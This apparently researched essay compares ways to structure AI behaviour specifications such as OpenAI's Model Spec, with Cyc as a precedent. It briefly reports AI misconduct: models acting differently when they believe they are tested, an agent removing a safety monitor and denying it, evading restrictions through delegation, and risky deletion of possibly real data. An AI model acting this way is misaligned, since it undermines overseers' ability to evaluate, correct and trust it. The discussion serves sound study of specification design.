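A model that has been given a rule can still rank it wrongly against other rules. *IHEval*, a benchmark from early 2025, tested models on conflicts between instructions of different authority, such as a system message that requires one format and a user message that requests another. Every model did much worse when the instructions conflicted than when they agreed, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Those models are now about two years old, and developers have since trained models specifically for this skill, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

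Eliav found in 2026 that, with 160 rules, moving them from the user's message to the system prompt helped two of the five models follow them, hurt two and made no difference to one. The experiment included no conflict between sources, so it doesn't test authority directly. But the result means maintainers can't assume a model will follow a rule more reliably because it is in the higher-ranking position, so they need to test each model.

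### Reasoning with defaults and exceptions

A model may also find the right rule and apply it badly. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, using statements such as "Birds fly". Several of the strongest models handled many of the problems well, but most models either treated such statements as true without exception or failed to distinguish a default conclusion from a certain one. Asking the models to reason step by step often made their answers worse.

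The labeling study found a similar weakness in a small model from 2026. When GPT-5.4 Nano used the full documents, 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 were over conversations that Nano flagged and Opus did not. Nano reacted to harmful words without applying the exclusions that followed them. For example, it treated fictional characters as real victims and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. GPT-5.4 Mini, the next larger model, was nearly as consistent as the full-sized model. Anyone using a small model to select contexts or check answers should therefore test it on exceptions in particular.

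The larger models still disagreed in 191 cases. The researchers examined a sample and found most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. Over 20 cases involved a rule about slurs and an exclusion for educational material. The documents included both without specifying which takes precedence, so the models needed a preference rule rather than better recall.

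### When the model chooses the wrong context

Some mistakes come from a model's default level of distrust toward the user. In the labeling study, people settled many ambiguous cases only by using their own view of how much to distrust the user. The documents included a "conservatism" level, such as high or moderate, to standardize this, but models given the same level still judged the same cases differently. Maintainers will probably do better to describe the evidence a context requires. "Use the fiction context if the user has asked for a story, script or game" is easier to apply consistently than "Be moderately willing to assume fiction".

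The Model Spec's advice to give an answer that works under several readings also helps when the context is uncertain. The model could answer the question about vampires by suggesting garlic and crucifixes "according to folklore", which suits a game designer and doesn't mislead anyone else. If no answer works in all the likely contexts, the model can ask the user. OpenAI (2025) advises models to think about which actions depend heavily on assumptions about the user's intent and goals. In a spec with contexts, that means asking only when the possible contexts call for different actions.

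### When the context changes

The right context can change within a conversation. Suppose a user writing an adventure story asks for a scene in which a character treats a snakebite by cutting the wound. The model writes it under the rules for fiction. The user then asks, "Would that actually work?" This is a factual question, and the model should answer that cutting the wound can make the injury worse. If it stays in the fiction context, it may defend the character's treatment.

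The opposite mistake is to drop a rule that still applies. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that tested whether models kept following users' requirements over 50-turn conversations. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a requirement midway restored accuracy at first, but accuracy then declined faster than before.

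Reminding a model of its rules can help it follow them. In an earlier benchmark with conversations of up to 20 turns, the share of requirements that models followed rose by an average of 22 percentage points when all the requirements were repeated at the end of the input. A system that selects rules could therefore determine the context again at each turn and place the current rules near the latest message. It would also have to remove the rules of any context that had ended, or the model would receive both the old rules and the current ones.

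Delegation creates a related problem, because the agent receiving a task may not see the conversation that established its context. A model that knows its user is 15 should pass that on when it asks another agent to write the story. The October 2026 Model Spec adds that a model must not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, according to Mowshowitz. Losing a restriction by accident is different from evading it, but may have the same result for the user.

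### The Model Spec's guidance on context

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section, "consider context carefully", on memories, earlier conversations, files, search results and the output of other tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes it in detail. Under this section, a model should carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat them. It should use such information only where relevant and in proportion, and must not make unsupported claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten.

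In one Model Spec example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The Model Spec counts both ordering immediately and flatly refusing as violations, because the first ignores the earlier request and the second gives it too much weight. The model should ask whether the user intends to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

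If the later instruction always took precedence, the model would order the cake. But the user made the earlier request specifically for occasions like this one, so the new request doesn't automatically cancel it. The user may well have planned the dessert for a birthday, though, in which case it isn't an impulse purchase. The model can't tell which context it is in, so it should ask a short question, which takes little time.

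### When a user misdescribes the situation

Users sometimes describe their situation wrongly. They may be mistaken, leave out something they consider unimportant, or lie to get an answer the model would otherwise withhold. The model usually can't verify what they say, and demanding proof would make it useless to the many people who tell the truth.

How much the model should rely on a claim depends on what happens if it is false. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of relaxing a rule if it is, and H the harm of relaxing the rule if it isn't. Relaxing the rule is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as:

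p > H / (B + H)

When a user claims to be a teacher and asks for the answers to a worksheet, the harm of helping if the claim is false is perhaps equal to the benefit of helping if it is true. The claim then only needs to be more likely true than false. For a request where the harm is 99 times the benefit, the claim must be more than 99% likely to be true, and a stranger's unsupported word can't justify that much confidence. Such cases need a hard rule, as suggested earlier for the most important protections.

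### Rules that must not depend on the inferred context

The same calculation applies when nobody is lying and the model draws its own conclusion. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a computer system and finds a database named "test_customers". Deleting it without asking saves a minute, but if the records are real, the company loses them. If that loss is a thousand times as bad as the delay, the agent should be more than 99.9% sure the records are invented before deleting them, and the database's name isn't enough evidence for that.

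The Model Spec's root-level rule on side effects in apparent simulations doesn't require such an estimate. Its exception requires an explicit instruction rather than an inference, so a person has to specify the context, as in Cyc. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the same reasoning applies to all of an action's effects. In the database example, deletion might be what the agent was asked to do rather than a side effect.

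According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's reason for the rule is that a company can measure a model's safety properly only if the model behaves the same way in training, evaluation and real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) illustrates the problem with an experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The test environment tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut, and it did so in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that the newer model's behavior can depend heavily on whether it thinks it is being tested.

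*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of automated audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema argues that Anthropic hasn't reported how strongly, or in which direction, this changes the model's behavior. Under Claude's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and should act as if the consequences may be real. Including such a rule evidently hasn't been enough to make the model follow it, so maintainers need to test whether behavior changes with the apparent context, even for rules meant to apply everywhere.

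A model can more safely infer that a context applies when the context adds protection than when it removes it. In the October 2026 version, the principles for users under 18 are part of the section on minimizing harm. The section's other rules still apply to minors, and the additional ones include involving a trusted adult when safety is at stake. If the model doesn't recognize that a user is 15, it misses the additional rules but still follows the rest. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, it may be overcautious, which is annoying but easier to correct. For a context that removes protection, such as one that allows an agent to delete files in a simulation, the maintainers should require an explicit instruction from someone authorized to give it.

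## Judging whether the division is worth making

Dividing a spec takes work, and a model may still choose the wrong context, so maintainers need to know whether the divided spec works better than the original. A search found no published trials comparing the same spec in flat and divided form. Xie and colleagues detect conflicts but leave repairing them to future research.

The nearest evidence is a single repair described in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026). A team kept a growing file of rules for its coding agents. One rule required code to release every object of a certain type after use. Another prohibited releasing one such object, a web client, if a shared "factory" had supplied it. Someone noticed the contradiction during a code review, and the team narrowed the first rule. They only had to check how the software framework behaves. No such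 check can settle what to do with the commented script, so we can infer little from this success about the harder conflicts.

### A trial that would settle the question

While dividing a spec, maintainers also decide how to resolve its conflicts. If they compared the divided spec only with the original, they couldn't tell whether the division or those decisions caused any difference in results. The trial therefore also needs a flat, undivided version that contains the same decisions.

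| Version | Content | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The current rules | As published |
| Repaired | The current rules plus the new decisions | Flat, with every condition written into each rule that needs it |
| Divided | Same as the repaired version | Contexts, each with its assumptions stated once |
| Selected | Same as the divided version | The model receives only the contexts that a selector picks |

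Comparing the repaired and divided versions shows the effect of dividing. To write the repaired version, the maintainers lift every rule out of its context, as in the earlier "Add no comments" example. Reviewers should check that the two wordings of each rule mean the same thing.

The same models must answer the same requests under every version. The easiest way to do this is to put the text in the prompt. Training the models on the text would be closer to how companies use their specs. But two training runs on identical text can produce somewhat different models, so researchers would need several runs per version.

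### What to measure

Researchers could count the conflicts in each version with VeriSpec, but a fall from five confirmed conflicts to two could easily be chance. The count also depends on which model does the audit. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested whether two models could spot conflicts between existing coding rules and new rules written to oppose them. One model found nine of the eleven relevant pairs, and the other found five. In a separate test, a rule about preserving types of data conflicted with a rule about invalid input, but the two had no vocabulary in common, and neither model noticed the conflict in five attempts.

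Planting known conflicts in both versions would help test whether the audit detects them equally well. Suppose the researchers add 40 to each version, and the audit finds 30 in the flat text but only 20 in the divided one. The audit is then less sensitive to conflicts in the divided text, so a lower count of real conflicts there would be weak evidence that it has fewer.

To measure agreement, three judges apply each version to the same responses. The stress test by Zhang and colleagues provides a baseline kappa of 0.42. With 880 responses, the margin of error on an agreement rate near 72% is about three percentage points. Judges may agree on a reading that the writers never intended, so the writers should record their own verdicts on a sample before the trial begins.

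To test whether a model treats like cases alike, researchers need matched requests. For example, the model should treat a faulty script the same way in Python and in JavaScript, but it should respond differently if the user says the fault is part of a debugging exercise. Researchers need both comparisons because a model that refused every request would pass the first.

OpenAI also wants people to know what to expect from its models by reading the Model Spec. Researchers could test this by having volunteers read one version and predict what the model will do. They should also include everyday requests, such as the 596 prompts that Guo and Wolfe wrote, because fixing rare conflicts isn't worthwhile if it makes ordinary answers worse.

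### How many scenarios the trial needs

When OpenAI's models disagreed strongly in the stress test, all five failed in 5.1% of scenarios. Suppose researchers want to detect whether dividing the spec halves that rate, to 2.55%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of scenarios per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With these rates, the formula gives:

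n = 7.84 × (0.0484 + 0.0248) / 0.00065 ≈ 880

With five models and two versions, that makes 8,800 responses and, with three judges rating each one, 26,400 judgments. An AI company could easily manage this. Detecting smaller effects or using easier scenarios would take more responses.

| Scenarios | Fall to detect | Number per version |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 5.1% to 2.55% | 880 |
| High disagreement | 5.1% to 4.08% | 6,600 |
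| Random | 1.1% to 0.55% | 4,200 |

Difficult scenarios are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues analyzed more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially from one another on over 70,000 of them.

The formula assumes that each version is tested on its own scenarios. If researchers test both versions on the same scenarios, they can compare the results scenario by scenario and need fewer of them. Suppose 102 of 2,000 scenarios fail under the flat text and 51 fail under the divided text, which fixes 66 failures and causes 15 new ones. About 490 scenarios would be enough to detect a difference of that size. The reduction is smaller if the two texts fail on largely different scenarios.

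Researchers shouldn't rely on the failure rate alone, because maintainers could lower it by deleting rules or making them so vague that they are hard to break. The matched requests would reveal this, because a model is less likely to treat similar cases alike when its rules are vaguer.

### What Cyc cost and what people used it for

Until someone runs such a trial, Cyc is the main precedent for dividing rules into contexts on a large scale. Building it took four decades and 2,000 person-years, according to Lenat and Marcus. An archival history by the essayist Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025), puts the cost at $200 million and the number of statements at about 30 million. Together, these figures work out to less than $7 and about eight minutes of work per statement.

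Lenat expected this investment to produce a system that could learn by itself. Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that hopes for the next ten years were "very high". Liu concludes that the project failed, because the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

Cycorp nevertheless stayed in business. US military and intelligence agencies probably provided about half of its funding before 2010, and commercial work has provided all of it since 2016. Its known commercial applications used standard methods, such as combining databases and retrieving information, which larger companies also offered.

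A medical project for the US National Library of Medicine came closer to using Cyc's distinctive abilities. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic worked with records of patients' genomes and diseases. Statistical methods had found many correlations between mutations and diseases, but a large share were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. In one case, the chain led from a mutation through a gene, a protein and a chemical reaction to a disturbance in bone tissue, and so to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the records.

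### What outside examiners found

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994. Stoffer's student paper *CYC: Building HAL* (2000) reports that Cyc seemed unstable and worked only within a narrow range. Pratt had prepared questions such as whether Tom can be taller than himself, but he never got to ask them, and he concluded that he had expected too much.

A mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, adds details of the visit. Cyc knew that bread was food, but it didn't know that bread wasn't a drink or that food and drink are normally different things. The post describes Cyc as very good at combining the facts it had, but calls its common sense "extremely spotty".

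Yuret's review, *Microtheories*, questions the effort to keep Cyc consistent. A program could instead record who entered each statement and when, then give every conflicting answer with its source. A model can't act on two conflicting rules at once, and such a record wouldn't settle which one to follow. But it would help a spec's maintainers, who could ask the people who wrote the conflicting rules what each was for.

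In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself. He thinks it at least demonstrated the importance of frameworks that go beyond logic.

None of these examiners compared Cyc with and without contexts. Pratt found gaps in Cyc's knowledge, and Liu judged Cyc as an attempt at general intelligence. Cyc could have fallen short in both respects even with an excellent system of contexts. The most relevant evidence is still Lenat's own complaint in 1998 that the work of placing statements in contexts had offset the benefits.

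### Lenat and Marcus's defense

Lenat and Marcus argued in 2023 that people can trust an AI in important matters only if they can check its reasoning. Cyc can often produce an argument of a hundred steps in seconds, and it records the origin of every statement it uses. They thought the language models of the time couldn't do this reliably. ChatGPT told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it said there was no way to know.

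Cyc's builders also answered the complaint that reasoning over so much knowledge must be too slow. They had first looked for one general method that could reason about everything, which Lenat and Marcus call a trap. They instead wrote over 1,100 specialized reasoners for tasks such as solving quadratic equations and working out whether one place is inside another. They kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team then switched it off with no loss to Cyc. Maintainers of a spec might similarly add elaborate machinery, such as bridge rules, only after simpler scoped rules have proved inadequate.

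Lenat and Marcus proposed that language models and systems like Cyc check each other; they didn't want to replace language models. For example, a language model could draft formal statements, and Cyc could test whether it could already prove or disprove them. In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus also says that Cyc couldn't be a drop-in replacement, but argues that someone still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense.

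Part of this case is out of date. Current models rarely make mistakes like the one about Romeo, and they acquired most of their common sense without anyone writing it down. Much of the praise for Cyc also comes from people with a stake in it, and some of it is marketing, such as Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021).

A stronger argument for dividing a spec is that it could make the rules easier to inspect. Lenat and Marcus wanted everyone affected by an AI to be able to read its current ethical principles, and a divided spec could show readers which rules apply to their situation. But Cyc's chain of reasoning is the process that produced its answer, whereas a model may cite a rule that had little influence on what it did, so readers would still need tests of the model's behavior.

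### Which of Cyc's difficulties a spec would share

Many of Cyc's difficulties came from its size or its aims, and a spec of a few hundred rules would avoid them.

| Difficulty in Cyc | Would a spec share it? |
|---|---|
| People had to write down common sense by hand | No, because models already have most of it |
| Reasoning over millions of statements was slow | No |
| Placing statements took a long time | Only slightly |
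| Larger teams got less done | Probably |
| Choosing the context for a question was an open problem | Yes |
| Staff left assumptions unstated | Yes |
| Few outsiders could test the system | Only if the company keeps the spec or the model private |

Placing rules in contexts takes little work at this scale. Even if the maintainers of the Model Spec spent a full working day on each of the 405 rules, they would need less than two person-years, a thousandth of what Cyc took.

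Coordination may be harder. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and anyone at the company can propose changes. When many people add rules, they need to agree on what each context assumes, or they will put similar rules in different contexts.

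The problem of choosing a context is worse for a spec than it was for Cyc, because a chatbot's users don't name one.

### Judgment guided by explained values

Besides writing a flat list of rules or a divided one, companies can explain what they value and why, and train the model to work out the rest.

Suppose a user tells an agent to send a furious email to a colleague. The October 2026 Model Spec mentions an angry email as something a user might regret on reflection. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes allows the model to raise such considerations, but forbids it from treating its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. A model that understands both points can ask "Are you sure?" without needing a special rule for emails, angry resignation letters or sarcastic product reviews.

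Anthropic gives another argument for this approach in Claude's constitution. Training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader than intended. If a model learns to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional subject, even when this doesn't serve the user, it may also learn to put protecting itself above helping people.

Someone who favors contexts could reply that the rule was too broad. In a context for users in danger, recommending that they seek help makes sense, so the model would learn nothing bad from following the rule. But this works only for situations the writers foresaw, and the argument for using judgment is based on situations they didn't foresee.

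OpenAI's March 2026 article gives the best argument against relying on judgment alone. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because success has objective criteria. But many questions about a model's behavior have no answer that everyone accepts, and intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which requests the model should refuse, because the model would make all those decisions.

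Supporters of explained values can answer that they publish the explanations too, so the public can criticize them. Constantin reports that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance in its October revision. The explanations may also include guidance on trade-offs. However, broad values leave much to dispute. Mowshowitz notes that few people would object to OpenAI's five values, but says they are "frequently in conflict".

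OpenAI's position is between the two sides. In March it wrote that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters, and in October it put more weight on judgment while keeping the chain of command. Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions alongside its account of Claude's character, so the practical disagreement is about how much to settle in advance.

OpenAI notes that the Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but this advice is no longer needed because newer models learn to do so in training. Rules that make up for a model's lack of skill will probably become obsolete, but rules that record a choice between values will not, because greater capability doesn't help a model know whether OpenAI wants it to prioritize following a user's wording or producing working code.

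### A short ranked list

A short list of ranked values lets its writers think through every combination. Five values form only ten pairs, whereas the five dimensions suggested earlier for dividing a spec produce 48 pairs of contexts that can overlap. Users can also remember the list, and maintainers have little to update.

Ranking values is difficult because someone has to decide which value each rule serves. Newsroom America summarizes OpenAI's value of care as including work that people can rely on. On that definition, the rule that code should run belongs to care, and the rule against unrequested changes belongs to faithfulness. If faithfulness ranks higher, the model doesn't add the missing colon. But the user probably intends to run the script, so one could equally say that faithfulness requires working code. Both rules then serve the same value, and the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict.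 The result depends on how the rules are classified, and the list contains no guidance on classifying them.

Supporters of ranking could reply that a short list is meant only for major conflicts, such as honesty against loyalty to a user, and that models can use common sense for missing colons. This is reasonable when values differ greatly in importance, but it leaves the maintainers with the same question about all the other conflicts.

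### Worked examples as precedents

OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution together with case law. No constitution can anticipate every case, so courts add rulings that later courts reason from. Worked examples can serve the same purpose in a spec. Each example gives a request, an acceptable answer and usually an unacceptable one, and the model can apply the decision to similar requests.

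Examples can convey distinctions that are difficult to put into a rule. The Model Spec says that a model should be warm but should not lie, and discusses how these can conflict. A sample conversation can show how much tact is acceptable more precisely than another sentence about politeness could. Examples also help readers understand the existing text. In work by Xie and colleagues, examples resolved some of the false conflicts that a model reported.

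A precedent is useful only if the model can tell which new cases resemble it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. In the lava cake example, the model should check before placing the order. An agent that followed the tobacco example would send the furious email without comment, while one that followed the cake example would ask first.

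A lawyer would look for the feature that explains both decisions. The user who ordered cake had earlier asked for help resisting impulses, and the tobacco entrepreneur had not. If that difference is decisive, the agent should send the email unless its user has made a similar request. If what matters is that an order is harder to take back than a draft plan, the agent should ask. The writers could add a third example or state the reason, and a stated reason would be very like a rule.

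OpenAI therefore recommends examples near a decision boundary, with little irrelevant detail and a clear resolution. Mowshowitz complains that many of the October examples have overdetermined answers, but he is criticizing how OpenAI carried out this recommendation, not the use of examples in general. A set of easy examples will do little to change a model's behavior in hard cases.

### Whether any fixed text is enough

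A more radical criticism of all these approaches is that any fixed text is bound to fail, because people disagree about values, their values change, and models meet situations that nobody foresaw. On this view, arranging the text better can improve it but can't prevent the failure.

Lenat and Marcus accept most of the premises. They describe ethical principles as complicated, conflicting and "ever-changing". They propose using contexts to revise the principles and keeping only a small core permanent, including everyone's right to inspect the principles. OpenAI similarly lists the ability to revise the Model Spec as one of its three criteria for success, along with making it understandable and useful for decisions.

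Revision only partly answers the criticism, because maintainers usually revise a rule after something has gone wrong. Fixing the rule afterward is acceptable if the failure was a clumsy joke, but not if it was a deleted database. For irreversible actions, the specification needs a way to stop the action before it does damage in an unforeseen case, such as a requirement to ask first.

Even a perfect spec wouldn't guarantee good behavior. Constantin reports that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had taken out a safety monitor and later denied it. It's hard to believe that the agent did this because two rules about monitors conflicted. If a model breaks clear rules, its developers need better training and oversight, and dividing the spec would distract them from that work.

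### Choosing a remedy

Maintainers can choose a remedy for each conflict instead of adopting one approach for the whole spec.

| Situation | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One rule's reason doesn't apply in some recognizable kind of case | Scope that rule | Pointing out false premises in text that a user wants translated |
| Several rules need the same condition | Create a context | Rules for output that a program will read |
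| Both reasons apply, and the same one should usually win | Write a preference rule | Obeying the law and telling users about omissions |
| The right answer depends on details that are hard to state generally | Add a worked example | Being tactful without lying |
| Cases are rare, varied and easy to put right | Leave it to judgment | Whether to return a user's joke |
| A mistake would be serious and permanent | Write a hard rule or require explicit permission | Deleting records that may be real |

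Scoping rules to a context is most useful when the model can recognize that context reliably. A developer can state that a program will read the output, so a context for such output is a safe choice. Whether a user is "emotionally vulnerable" is much harder to determine. If maintainers defined a context that way, different models would draw its boundary in different places, and disagreement about when the rules apply would replace the conflict between them.

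A preference rule takes less work than dividing the spec when only two rules conflict. Suppose maintainers need an hour to place and check each rule in a divided spec, or 405 hours in total. Resolving the five conflicts that Xie and colleagues confirmed would take only 40 hours, even at a full eight-hour day for each. To justify dividing the entire spec, maintainers would therefore need to expect benefits beyond removing the known conflicts, such as shorter prompts, easier revision or fewer mistakes when they add rules.

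Before dividing the whole specification, they could separate out one group of rules that already share a condition, such as the rules for output that a program will read, and test the result on matched requests. If the model does no better than with the repaired flat version, they have lost a few days' work.

Additions tend to accumulate, so maintainers also need a test for removing them. The rulebooks in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* include a rule only if some borderline case would be unresolved without it. A spec's maintainers could periodically remove each exception, example and preference rule, one at a time, and rerun their tests. If removing one doesn't change the results, they can probably delete it, unless it guards against something too rare or too serious for the tests to cover.

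Leaving a conflict to the model's judgment is sensible when the maintainers can't agree on an answer or when the best answer varies from one user to the next. They should record that the gap is deliberate so that nobody mistakes it for an oversight. They can then collect the model's decisions and look at how they vary. Hardly anyone will mind if the model jokes back with some users and not others, but the maintainers should write a rule if it tells some parents about a danger to their child and reassures others in the same position.
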